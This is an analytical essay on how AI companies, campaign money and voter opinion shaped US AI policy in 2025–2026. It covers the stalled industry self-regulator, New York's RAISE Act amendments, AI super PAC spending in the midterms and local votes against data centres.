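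Tanglis and O'Grady found a revolving door in electricity regulation, a part of AI policy that lobbying filings hardly cover. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the electricity markets that data centres depend on, and companies try to influence it through meetings of market participants, which don't appear in lobbying data. Former FERC chairman Rich Glick's consulting firm represents a data-centre trade group in the meetings of PJM, the electricity market for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Another former commissioner, Allison Clements, is a partner at a firm that works to promote data centres. These jobs are legal, and the former commissioners' knowledge of the subject makes them worth hiring.

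Earlier research on AI policy relied mostly on insiders' observations. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which firms influence which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten influence over academics. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their answers help identify channels to investigate, but they don't show how often each one worked. The interviews also predate Trump's return to office, and by 2026 much of American AI policy depended on who could reach the president by phone.

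### The self-regulator that never started

The plan that stalled in September 2026 had come from the industry. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and briefed senior officials on the idea. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerages. A federal regulator reviews changes to those rules. The Treasury and the White House science office soon drafted an outline of a similar body, through which the main AI laboratories would regulate their own frontier models, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report.

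In mid-August officials described the plan for a new AI regulator to Trump and to several large firms, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, which summarizes Business Insider's reporting, the regulator would have tested models for risks before their release. The plan got as far as a draft executive order, which two people who had seen it described to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

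Accounts of what happened next differ. The first reports, in early September, described a call between Trump and Mark Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, credits the story to Politico and writes that Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) credits Business Insider and adds that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to scrap the plan, which makes the call look less like aggressive lobbying. Zuckerberg argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. The articles overlap so much that they probably rest on the same few sources, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

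WIRED later gave the calls more weight, reporting that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, Zuckerberg and other executives telephoned Trump in August to object, after which the plan did not advance. The Wall Street Journal named a slightly different group. It reported that Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who worried that the new body would concentrate influence in the hands of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each met Trump. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026) summarises the Journal's account in Korean.

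That worry was self-interested, but it had some basis. A Google scientist had proposed the body, and the firms with the best models would have supplied much of the expertise for its tests. A standard written around their methods could have delayed their rivals by months. People who distrust the AI industry have a similar objection to such bodies. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier Washington Examiner argument that such bodies are opaque private organisations with powers that belong to government. The article still supports the idea for AI, partly because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow.

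The order of events gives some support to the claim that the calls killed the plan, since Trump heard the objections before he lost interest. But the plan was still under discussion on 4 September, about two weeks after Zuckerberg's call. Amodei's essay of 12 September then annoyed Trump's aides, according to WIRED's sources, and two days later Trump was calling AI fears a hoax. If Trump was already losing patience with the subject, he might have dropped the plan without the calls. He had also cancelled the May signing after a call from Sacks, as Lawfare recounts, so he was not neutral when he heard the objections.

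The calls probably still mattered. Several senior officials wanted more oversight, including Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a reprint of the Journal's report. Their plan's failure is hard to explain without the people who reached Trump directly. None of the accounts mentions an offer or a threat, so persuasion fits better than exchange, though "persuasion" may be too strong for telling Trump that his instincts were right. Hassabis's part looks more like a subsidy, because he gave a ready-made design to officials who already wanted one.

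The alternative, which Sacks proposed on a podcast released on 21 August, was no closer to government regulation. It was a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings, which he said had prevented more intrusive government intervention. Constantin therefore describes the argument inside the White House as being about how much self-regulation to have. Industry would indeed have run both bodies, but a FINRA-style body that tested every model before release could have constrained firms much more than a rating they were free to ignore.

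A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the 29 September agreement at a state dinner the week before. Under the agreement, each company answers to its own auditor and board, so there is no shared body for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to dominate. This removes the objection that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had raised. Amodei also signed, but according to the Associated Press, he told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

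A dated email telling Treasury staff to stop work and explaining why would settle much of this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and can demand such documents once they take control of the committees in January, although the White House may refuse to provide them.

### What changed in New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is easier to study because both versions of the text are public. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to pass her amendments the following year. New York governors often make such deals, so the bill a governor signs can differ from the law companies eventually have to obey.

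| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | With the governor's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
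| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Reports go to existing state agencies | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

The largest loss for supporters of the original bill was its ban on releasing models that posed a danger of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have let the state argue in court that a company should not have released a model at all. Under the amended law, the state can mainly argue that the company failed to publish, follow or report something.

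Some of the changes match what firms had asked for. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained publicly that the bill was too broad and could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a risk to smaller companies. Hochul's amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%. The cut fits his complaint about fines better than his concern for smaller companies, because the bill's duties applied only to developers that spent very large sums on computing. The new revenue threshold does help young laboratories with plenty of investors' money and few customers.

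Other changes went against the firms or did not help them. Companies still have to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most. The new office gives New York permanent staff to monitor the industry, which the original bill did not provide. Many in the industry had wanted no law at all, and an industry-funded super PAC later campaigned against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly. TechCrunch's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed her changes after the technology industry lobbied, but OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result while asking for a federal law.

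The changes may also have come from California, which enacted SB 53 in September 2025, between the two versions of the New York law. Much of the amended New York law follows SB 53. Hochul could have copied California because companies asked her to, because one set of rules is simpler, because a law like California's was safer politically after Trump's December order against burdensome state AI laws, or for several of these reasons. SB 53 was milder than the bill Newsom had vetoed, so firms may have won their main concessions in California and then only had to ask New York to follow.

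A researcher could compare the governor's first proposed amendments with the letters that companies sent her office, looking for shared wording and for requests that only one company made. Every company would want a lower fine, so an unusual exemption that helps a single firm would be much better evidence that the firm had influenced the text.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Although Anthropic campaigns for regulation, its private drafting deserves the same scrutiny as Meta's phone calls. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leaked bill would not require model evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws.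 The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Frontier Act, introduced by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had the widest support of any bill among House Democrats and AI executives that autumn. According to 凤凰网, auditors from the Commerce Department would work inside AI laboratories and could report serious incidents, and the government could halt development of a model that posed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI supported the bill publicly. Anthropic's draft would have made it harder to stop a model, because officials would first have to convince a judge, with evidence, that the danger was close. They might lose in court if they learned of a dangerous ability months before anyone was likely to use it.

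The draft included a narrow form of the power to block models, which Anthropic publicly supports, so the company had not reversed its position on that power. The part on state laws is harder to reconcile with its public position, which accepts pre-emption only under a strong federal law. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Anthropic may have privately wanted a weaker law than the one it advertised. Or it may have written the strongest bill it thought Trump might sign, in which case the draft reflects its view of what could become law more than its view of what safety requires. If Anthropic keeps the narrow blocking power in the revised text even when a stronger bill has a real chance of passing, the first explanation becomes more likely.

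The episode also shows that a disclosure filing would reveal little about this kind of lobbying. A finished bill is about the most valuable help a company can give a busy congressional office, yet a quarterly report could cover it with a few words about AI legislation. Publicity from the leak, unlike the disclosure rules, led Anthropic to promise changes within days.

### Do firms get what they pay for?

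The technology industry's political support does not always secure the policies it wants. Many technology executives had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone, but in June 2026 his administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to hold one back and began to build a system for vetting new ones. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) calls this an apparent "regulatory rug-pull". *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some executives told Politico that Trump's improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed.

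These complaints deserve some skepticism. An executive who says he misses Biden's rules may only want to embarrass the White House into backing off, and companies that helped end those rules can't expect much sympathy. But even a firm that hates regulation has reason to complain about unpredictability. Under a published rule, a company knows what to test and when it may sell, whereas an official's phone call can delay a product by weeks and may leave no written decision to challenge in court.

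By July, firms had adjusted to this. The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model, but Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded that companies now had to "keep the government happy". Influence therefore runs from the government to firms as well as from firms to the government. An executive who flatters the president at dinner might be seeking a favour or trying to avoid what happened to Anthropic.

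The firms also wanted different things, so they could not all have got their way. OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the May draft order, while other companies wanted a much shorter review, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls*. Hassabis proposed a self-regulator, and Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk objected to it. A simple count of industry wins would include the end of that plan, even though Hassabis had wanted it to go ahead.

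The firms did fairly well over the year. They faced surprise controls in June but had a self-policing agreement by the end of September, with no new federal law. Their access seems to have been most useful for stopping new institutions before they started, and much less useful for preventing sudden decisions by officials worried about security. This account of how access works is a guess based on a handful of cases from one unusual presidency, and a government with a slower, more formal process might behave quite differently.

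Access was also useful to companies when the policy was unwelcome. Large AI companies met officials in early August to clear up confusion about the unpublished testing framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes resentment among companies with less access. A large firm that learns the rules in a meeting can start preparing immediately, while a small one may have to guess what the tests cover until its own model is ready for release.

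## Weighing campaign money against voters' opinions

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. A super PAC network funded by AI investors and OpenAI's president had spent over $8 million against him. In November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. A politician deciding what to say about AI could conclude from Bores's loss that it is dangerous to become a target of the industry's spending, or from the ballot results that it is dangerous to be seen as the industry's friend.

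### How money could move a politician

Campaign money could affect AI policy by changing who holds office. If it does, funded candidates should do better than similar unfunded ones, and should vote differently from the opponents they beat. Comparing all funded and unfunded candidates is misleading because donors choose whom to fund. The comparison overstates the effect of money if donors back sure winners, and understates it if they try to rescue allies who are already in trouble.

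Donors could also use money to reward allies without changing any election result. A senator with a safe seat may still like having $500,000 of friendly advertising, and may want to keep the donor happy. Evidence of such an exchange would be a change in her position on the donor's issue, but not on others, soon after the money arrived.

The third possibility is fear. A super PAC that spends $10 million against one politician may change the behaviour of fifty others on whom it spends nothing. It is hard to measure what politicians avoid doing, but retiring members of Congress make a useful comparison, since no super PAC can hurt them at the next election. If members facing re-election stopped sponsoring AI bills after a well-publicised attack while retiring members carried on, fear would be the most likely reason, provided that both groups kept up their work on other subjects.

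### What research finds about donations and votes

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, who asked why there is so little money in American politics, also reviewed about three dozen studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side. Members' votes depended almost entirely on their own beliefs, their party and their voters. Roscoe and Jenkins (2005) were less dismissive of donations' influence in *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, finding an effect in about a third of the votes studied.

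In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) compared companies that had backed narrow winners with companies that had backed narrow losers. Luck decides many close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The share prices of the companies that had backed winners did no better.

These results may not carry over to super PACs. Most of the studies cover donations to candidates, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars each, and they can't detect bills that politicians were afraid to introduce. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models this kind of hidden influence, with an interest group that gets what it wants by threatening to fund a politician's opponent. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so its recorded donations stay small even when its influence is large. That could explain why there is so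 little money in politics, but it is hard to test because threats that are never carried out leave little evidence.

Advertising also works better in some elections than in others. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero, since most people already know which party they prefer. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels can't guide voters. A super PAC that wants to change who wins should therefore spend early, as the AI groups did.

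### The crypto industry's model

Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors, set the example in 2024. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a House member who lost a Senate primary in California, and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Most of its advertisements didn't mention crypto. When Brown lost, Fairshake claimed credit (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

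Brown's defeat is weaker evidence than Armstrong suggested. Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown, a Democrat, might have lost anyway. Fairshake's claim to have picked winners in 91% of its races is also unimpressive. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the industry mostly backed candidates who were going to win. Of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, 82% already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

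In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law that the industry wanted. They included Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin; Fairshake had spent about $10 million to help each of them. They may have voted for the bill out of gratitude or fear, but they may also have simply agreed with it, since Fairshake had good reason to pick candidates who already liked crypto. Trump's reversal on cryptocurrency had also made the bill much easier to pass.

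The AI industry hired some of the same people as the crypto industry. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Fairshake's spokesman Josh Vlasto also helps run Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network. An affiliated non-profit sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, much as Stand With Crypto had scored candidates on crypto. A questionnaire costs almost nothing and gets candidates to commit to positions before they know who will spend money in their races.

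### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single national standard for AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). It works through one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

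Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, began months later as a counterweight and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition is less strict than it sounds, because Anthropic's gift can free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger rules, and it may also expect to cope with them better than its competitors.

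Neither side talked much about AI when another subject worked better. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big told Utah voters to trust a Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Advertisements like these can win their funders a grateful ally, but they can't give him a mandate from his voters to deregulate AI.

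### The race against Bores

Think Big began attacking Bores in late 2025, spending $118,350 in a week. By the June primary in New York's 12th District, Leading the Future had spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Outside spending from all groups passed $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

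Bores's side had more AI money, but he lost to Lasher, yet the result is often used to show that the AI industry can end a career. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. If the advertisements did beat Bores, they may only have replaced one supporter of AI safety with another, which would have gained the industry little in that seat.

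The attack makes more sense as a warning to others. A state legislator considering an AI bill in 2027 now knows that it could bring her millions of dollars of hostile advertising if she ever runs for Congress, but also that a rival network might spend even more to support her. One early sign that the warning worked would be a fall in the number of AI safety bills from legislators who want higher office, compared with those who don't.

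After the primary, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. The industry may also have concluded that its money has more effect in primaries, or wanted to save money for the next threat it faces.

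### "Data Center Darline"

The industry put more money into South Carolina's Senate race than into any other competitive general election. Darline Graham, a Republican, had filled the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate, she said, "We need to build data centers." Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. They were tied at 48% in a late October poll by the New York Times and Siena, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

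Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from nearly $4.1 million (White) to $4.8 million (Sataua), probably because the counts include different groups. Andrews's side made the money a campaign issue, claiming in one advertisement that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". The donation may therefore have lost Graham votes that the advertisements it paid for didn't win back.

The nickname should not get credit for the whole result. Franzen notes that Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats that night, including one in Kansas, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. To estimate the AI money's effect, a researcher would compare Graham's losses with those of Republicans in similar states who took none of it.

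Newsweek had rated every House member on AI, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "boosters". That alone doesn't show their stance hurt them, because Republicans in Congress were fairly friendly to data centres on average. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 boosters in any random group of 15. A better test would compare how often boosters and sceptics lost in equally close districts.

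### Why the spending totals differ

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), published in July, cited CNBC in putting spending across the sector in the hundreds of millions. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026), published in mid-August, gave a far smaller figure for federal races, from White's database, Tech Influence Watch. The larger number must include money that groups had raised or promised, or had spent outside federal races. Most of the other totals are compatible once it is clear what each one counts.

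| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center, September | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI firms and their leading figures to super PACs and allied groups, spent or not |
| Chenoweth, mid-August | $107 million raised, $55.5 million spent | AI-focused groups, with spending in federal races only |
| Rouhandeh, October | Over $29 million by pro-AI groups and $21 million by sceptics | Direct spending for or against candidates, split by side |
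| Sledge, October | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First in primaries only |
| Sataua, November | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |
| White, November | $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs together |

White's total is the easiest to misuse because crypto groups account for about $170 million of it. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which fits Sataua's figure. The best figure for how much the AI industry spent on winning seats is $79 million, though it includes money from the side that wants more regulation. The gifts are more relevant to how much the industry could threaten to spend.

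### What voters told pollsters

Americans have said for years that they want AI regulated. Most of the polling around the midterms was about data centres, so the table includes two older national polls on regulation.

| Poll and sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
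| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI quickly even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Gallup, May 2026 | US adults | Would they favour or oppose an AI data centre in their area? | About 70% oppose |
| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | Ohioans | Would they favour a temporary ban on building new data centres? | 71% in favour |
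| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | Would they oppose a new data centre in their community? | 76% oppose |
| Same exit poll | Midterm voters | How much did AI and data centres matter to their vote for Congress? | 56% a crucial or major factor |

The 2025 Gallup poll is the most useful of these for AI regulation because 80% chose the rules even if they meant slower development. Its sponsor, a non-profit founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt to help America compete with China in technology, had no obvious reason to want that answer. Still, the question didn't specify the rules or mention China, and support might fall if people heard that a particular law would let Chinese firms catch up.

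The last row is easy to overinterpret. When a pollster asks about only one subject, people tend to call it important, partly because the question has just reminded them of it. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) welcomed the results but cautioned that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that voters also cared about the cost of living and corruption. An open question, such as "What was the main reason for your vote?", would give a lower and more reliable figure.

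### Local anger and national opinion

The ballot measures are better evidence of intensity, because people had to organise to get many of them onto the ballot. More than half came from citizens' initiatives and not from elected officials, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Ohio held 21 of the 41 measures, and several of its bans passed with over 70% of the vote. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres. (Ruddock mentions 13 states where most reports say ten, probably because she includes votes from earlier in the year.)

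These towns were not a random sample. People already fighting a developer were more likely to start a petition, and a few of the measures were only advisory (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). But Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in these contests sided against data centres, almost the same share as in the national exit poll, so the towns may have been unusually well organised but no more hostile to data centres than the rest of the country.

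A small angry group can matter more to a politician than a large group with a mild preference. Suppose a district has 200,000 voters and 70% of them want stricter rules for frontier AI firms. If only one in 200 of those supporters would change their vote over it, the issue moves 700 votes. If 5,000 people live near a planned data centre and 30% of them would change their vote to stop it, that issue moves 1,500. The politician then has more reason to worry about the data centre, even if national polls show broad support for stricter AI rules.

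Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, shows how quickly that anger can reach officials. Residents voted to recall the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre that Meta plans to build there, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Voters can't recall a mayor over the standards for testing an unreleased model. Those standards are also hard to follow, and most people don't see their effects until something goes wrong.

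Culpepper (2011) argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that business usually wins on technical subjects that voters ignore, but loses much of its advantage when they start to pay attention. If he is right, AI firms could lose badly on data centres and still get much of what they want on model testing. A record of stances should therefore score the two subjects separately.

Local votes still constrain frontier AI firms, whatever the voters' motives. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. One Texas site under construction is meant mostly to serve Anthropic, so a firm that campaigns for regulation may also lose computing power because of voters who are mainly worried about their electricity bills.

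### Did November show that money doesn't work?

The industry and its critics both quote win rates that can mislead. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto spending against him and for his opponent, Jon Husted.

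Losses in close races, on the other hand, can make campaign money look less effective than it was. A super PAC often spends the most on allies who are in danger of losing. If its advertising raises such a candidate's chances from 30% to 40%, the candidate will still lose six times in ten, even though the money helped. Graham may have received so much because the industry could see that she was losing.

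Both AI networks also faced a national swing to the Democrats, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. In Florida's 25th District, for example, Public First spent over $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported with about $260,000. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it would be unfair to treat Leading the Future's losses as proof that voters want regulation while attributing Public First's to bad luck.

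The AI networks also spent so little on contested seats in the autumn that November was a poor test of their power to change who wins. The results still make it less plausible that they could have saved unpopular allies by spending more, since crypto groups tried that in Ohio and failed.

The November results are even weaker evidence of how much politicians fear campaign spending. Win rates don't count a politician who dropped an AI bill in 2025 because she had read about Fairshake. White argues that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid, which is probably true of Fairshake. But a politician who survives a $64 million attack has still had a miserable year, and most are less well known than Brown. Crypto groups may also have around $90 million left for the next round, since *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they had spent just over $170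 million of about $260 million.

Politicians' fear of voters seems easier to document for 2026 than their fear of donors, because several of them changed position publicly, on dates that can be checked.

### Who changed position

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, is the clearest case. He signed a 20-year tax break for large data centres in 2015, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" at an event with Google. The record then runs as follows:

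- On 10 June 2026 he called for sweeping regulation of data centres in the 2027 legislative session, which Sentendrey (2026), in *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, reported as a change of stance.
- On 30 June he said that Texas should end the tax break and keep AI data centres out of rural neighbourhoods.
- In August he paused approvals to power up large new data centres and asked for an audit of every one seeking a grid connection.
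- On 21 September he stopped the state's environmental regulator from issuing them permits.
- On 3 November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a moratorium.
- On 13 November his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permits had resumed by 16 November.

Mesa (2026) points out in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that Hinojosa had predicted for months that Abbott would lift the pause after the election. Changed incentives explain the sequence well. Abbott grew tougher as rural opposition rose, and relaxed once he had no more votes to win. The official explanation is that the pause was always temporary and the review was complete. That can be checked, because the September directive also depended on a review by the state's water board. If the board had not finished by 13 November, the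 official explanation is doubtful.

On PolitiFact's scale, Abbott earns at least a Half Flip in each direction. His pause was still a real constraint while it lasted, and his motives made no difference to a developer waiting for a permit in October.

Husted changed his position less. As Ohio's lieutenant governor he had welcomed data centres, but as a senator he sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Groups sceptical of AI still spent more against him than against anyone else, and Brown called him "the face of data centers". A late change of position may not help a politician whose opponents can quote years of his earlier remarks. Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*, found other Republicans changing position in Michigan and Florida in August, less than a year after state leaders of both parties had competed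 to attract data centres.

Some apparent converts had held the same view all along. After the election, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to pass a moratorium on data centres before it lost its majority. But he had already co-sponsored a bill in February to require data centres to supply their own power, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The election made him more urgent and perhaps made his frightened colleagues more likely to listen.

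Many of the other changes are in who holds office. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine all want to pause data-centre construction, and Democrats won control of the commission that regulates electricity companies in Georgia. These changes should last longer than Abbott's, because the new officials won office promising them. Hinojosa still has to get her restrictions through the Texas legislature, whose session ends in mid-2027.

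### Preparing for a Democratic Congress

AI firms had begun to prepare before the vote for a Democratic Congress, where being too close to Trump could become a liability. Gold (2026) described these preparations in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, three days after the firms' leaders signed the Joint Commitment with Trump. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said after the election that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

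As part of this preparation, the industry spent money on both parties. Rouhandeh counted $18.5 million of pro-AI spending on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, a fairly even split for an industry whose agenda was so closely tied to a Republican president. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have been conceding a mistake by his own company's president, or distancing OpenAI from spending that had become embarrassing. Lower spending by OpenAI's leaders in 2027 and 2028 would be better evidence of a change than his remark.

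OpenAI's public support for the Frontier Act gave it another way to work with Democrats. A company that expects regulation has reason to help write it, especially if the law would also override stricter state rules. Democrats can now ask for more in return for overriding those rules than Republicans did.

Trump's veto power also helps the firms. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto will push a Congress inclined towards heavy regulation to pass a lighter law. Cato wants that outcome, but the vote count supports the prediction, since Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Those Republicans are the members to watch in 2027. They have seen colleagues lose after taking AI money, but they also know that Leading the Future still has some $20 million to spend in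 their primaries.

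## Testing other explanations: security findings, growth and rivalry with China

Officials can change their positions on AI because they see evidence that a new model can break into a bank's computer systems, worry that a strict rule will drive investment away, or conclude that China is catching up. Any of these can happen without their hearing from a lobbyist, a donor or an angry voter. These explanations lead to different predictions about when officials will act, which firms they will act against and what reasons they will give.

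If an official is responding to a security finding, we should expect her to act soon after learning of it, restrict every model with the dangerous ability regardless of who makes it, and relax the restrictions once the problem is fixed. If she depends on firms' investment, we should expect her to be lenient with the whole industry, particularly when companies are choosing where to build or the economy looks weak. If she is worried about China, we should expect her to tighten controls on whatever helps Chinese firms and spare American firms and allies.

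An official's wording is the weakest of these tests, since officials tend to give every good reason they have. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, mentioned all three explanations in one sentence in June 2026. He said he was balancing innovation and safety to "make sure that we can maintain our lead" over China, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*.

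### From the Mythos warning to a new policy

The timing of the administration's first moves in spring 2026 fits well with the explanation that a security finding prompted them. On 20 March the White House published a framework for Congress that, according to GZERO Media (2026), would largely have given AI companies free rein. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

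Within days, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of bank chiefs to warn them about the model. Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed this on television (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, whose company was still fighting the government in court, as Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) first reported. By 6 May Hassett was telling Fox Business that future models should be released only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, notes that officials now talked about immediate threats to national security, and much less about the ethical and existential worries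 of the Biden years.

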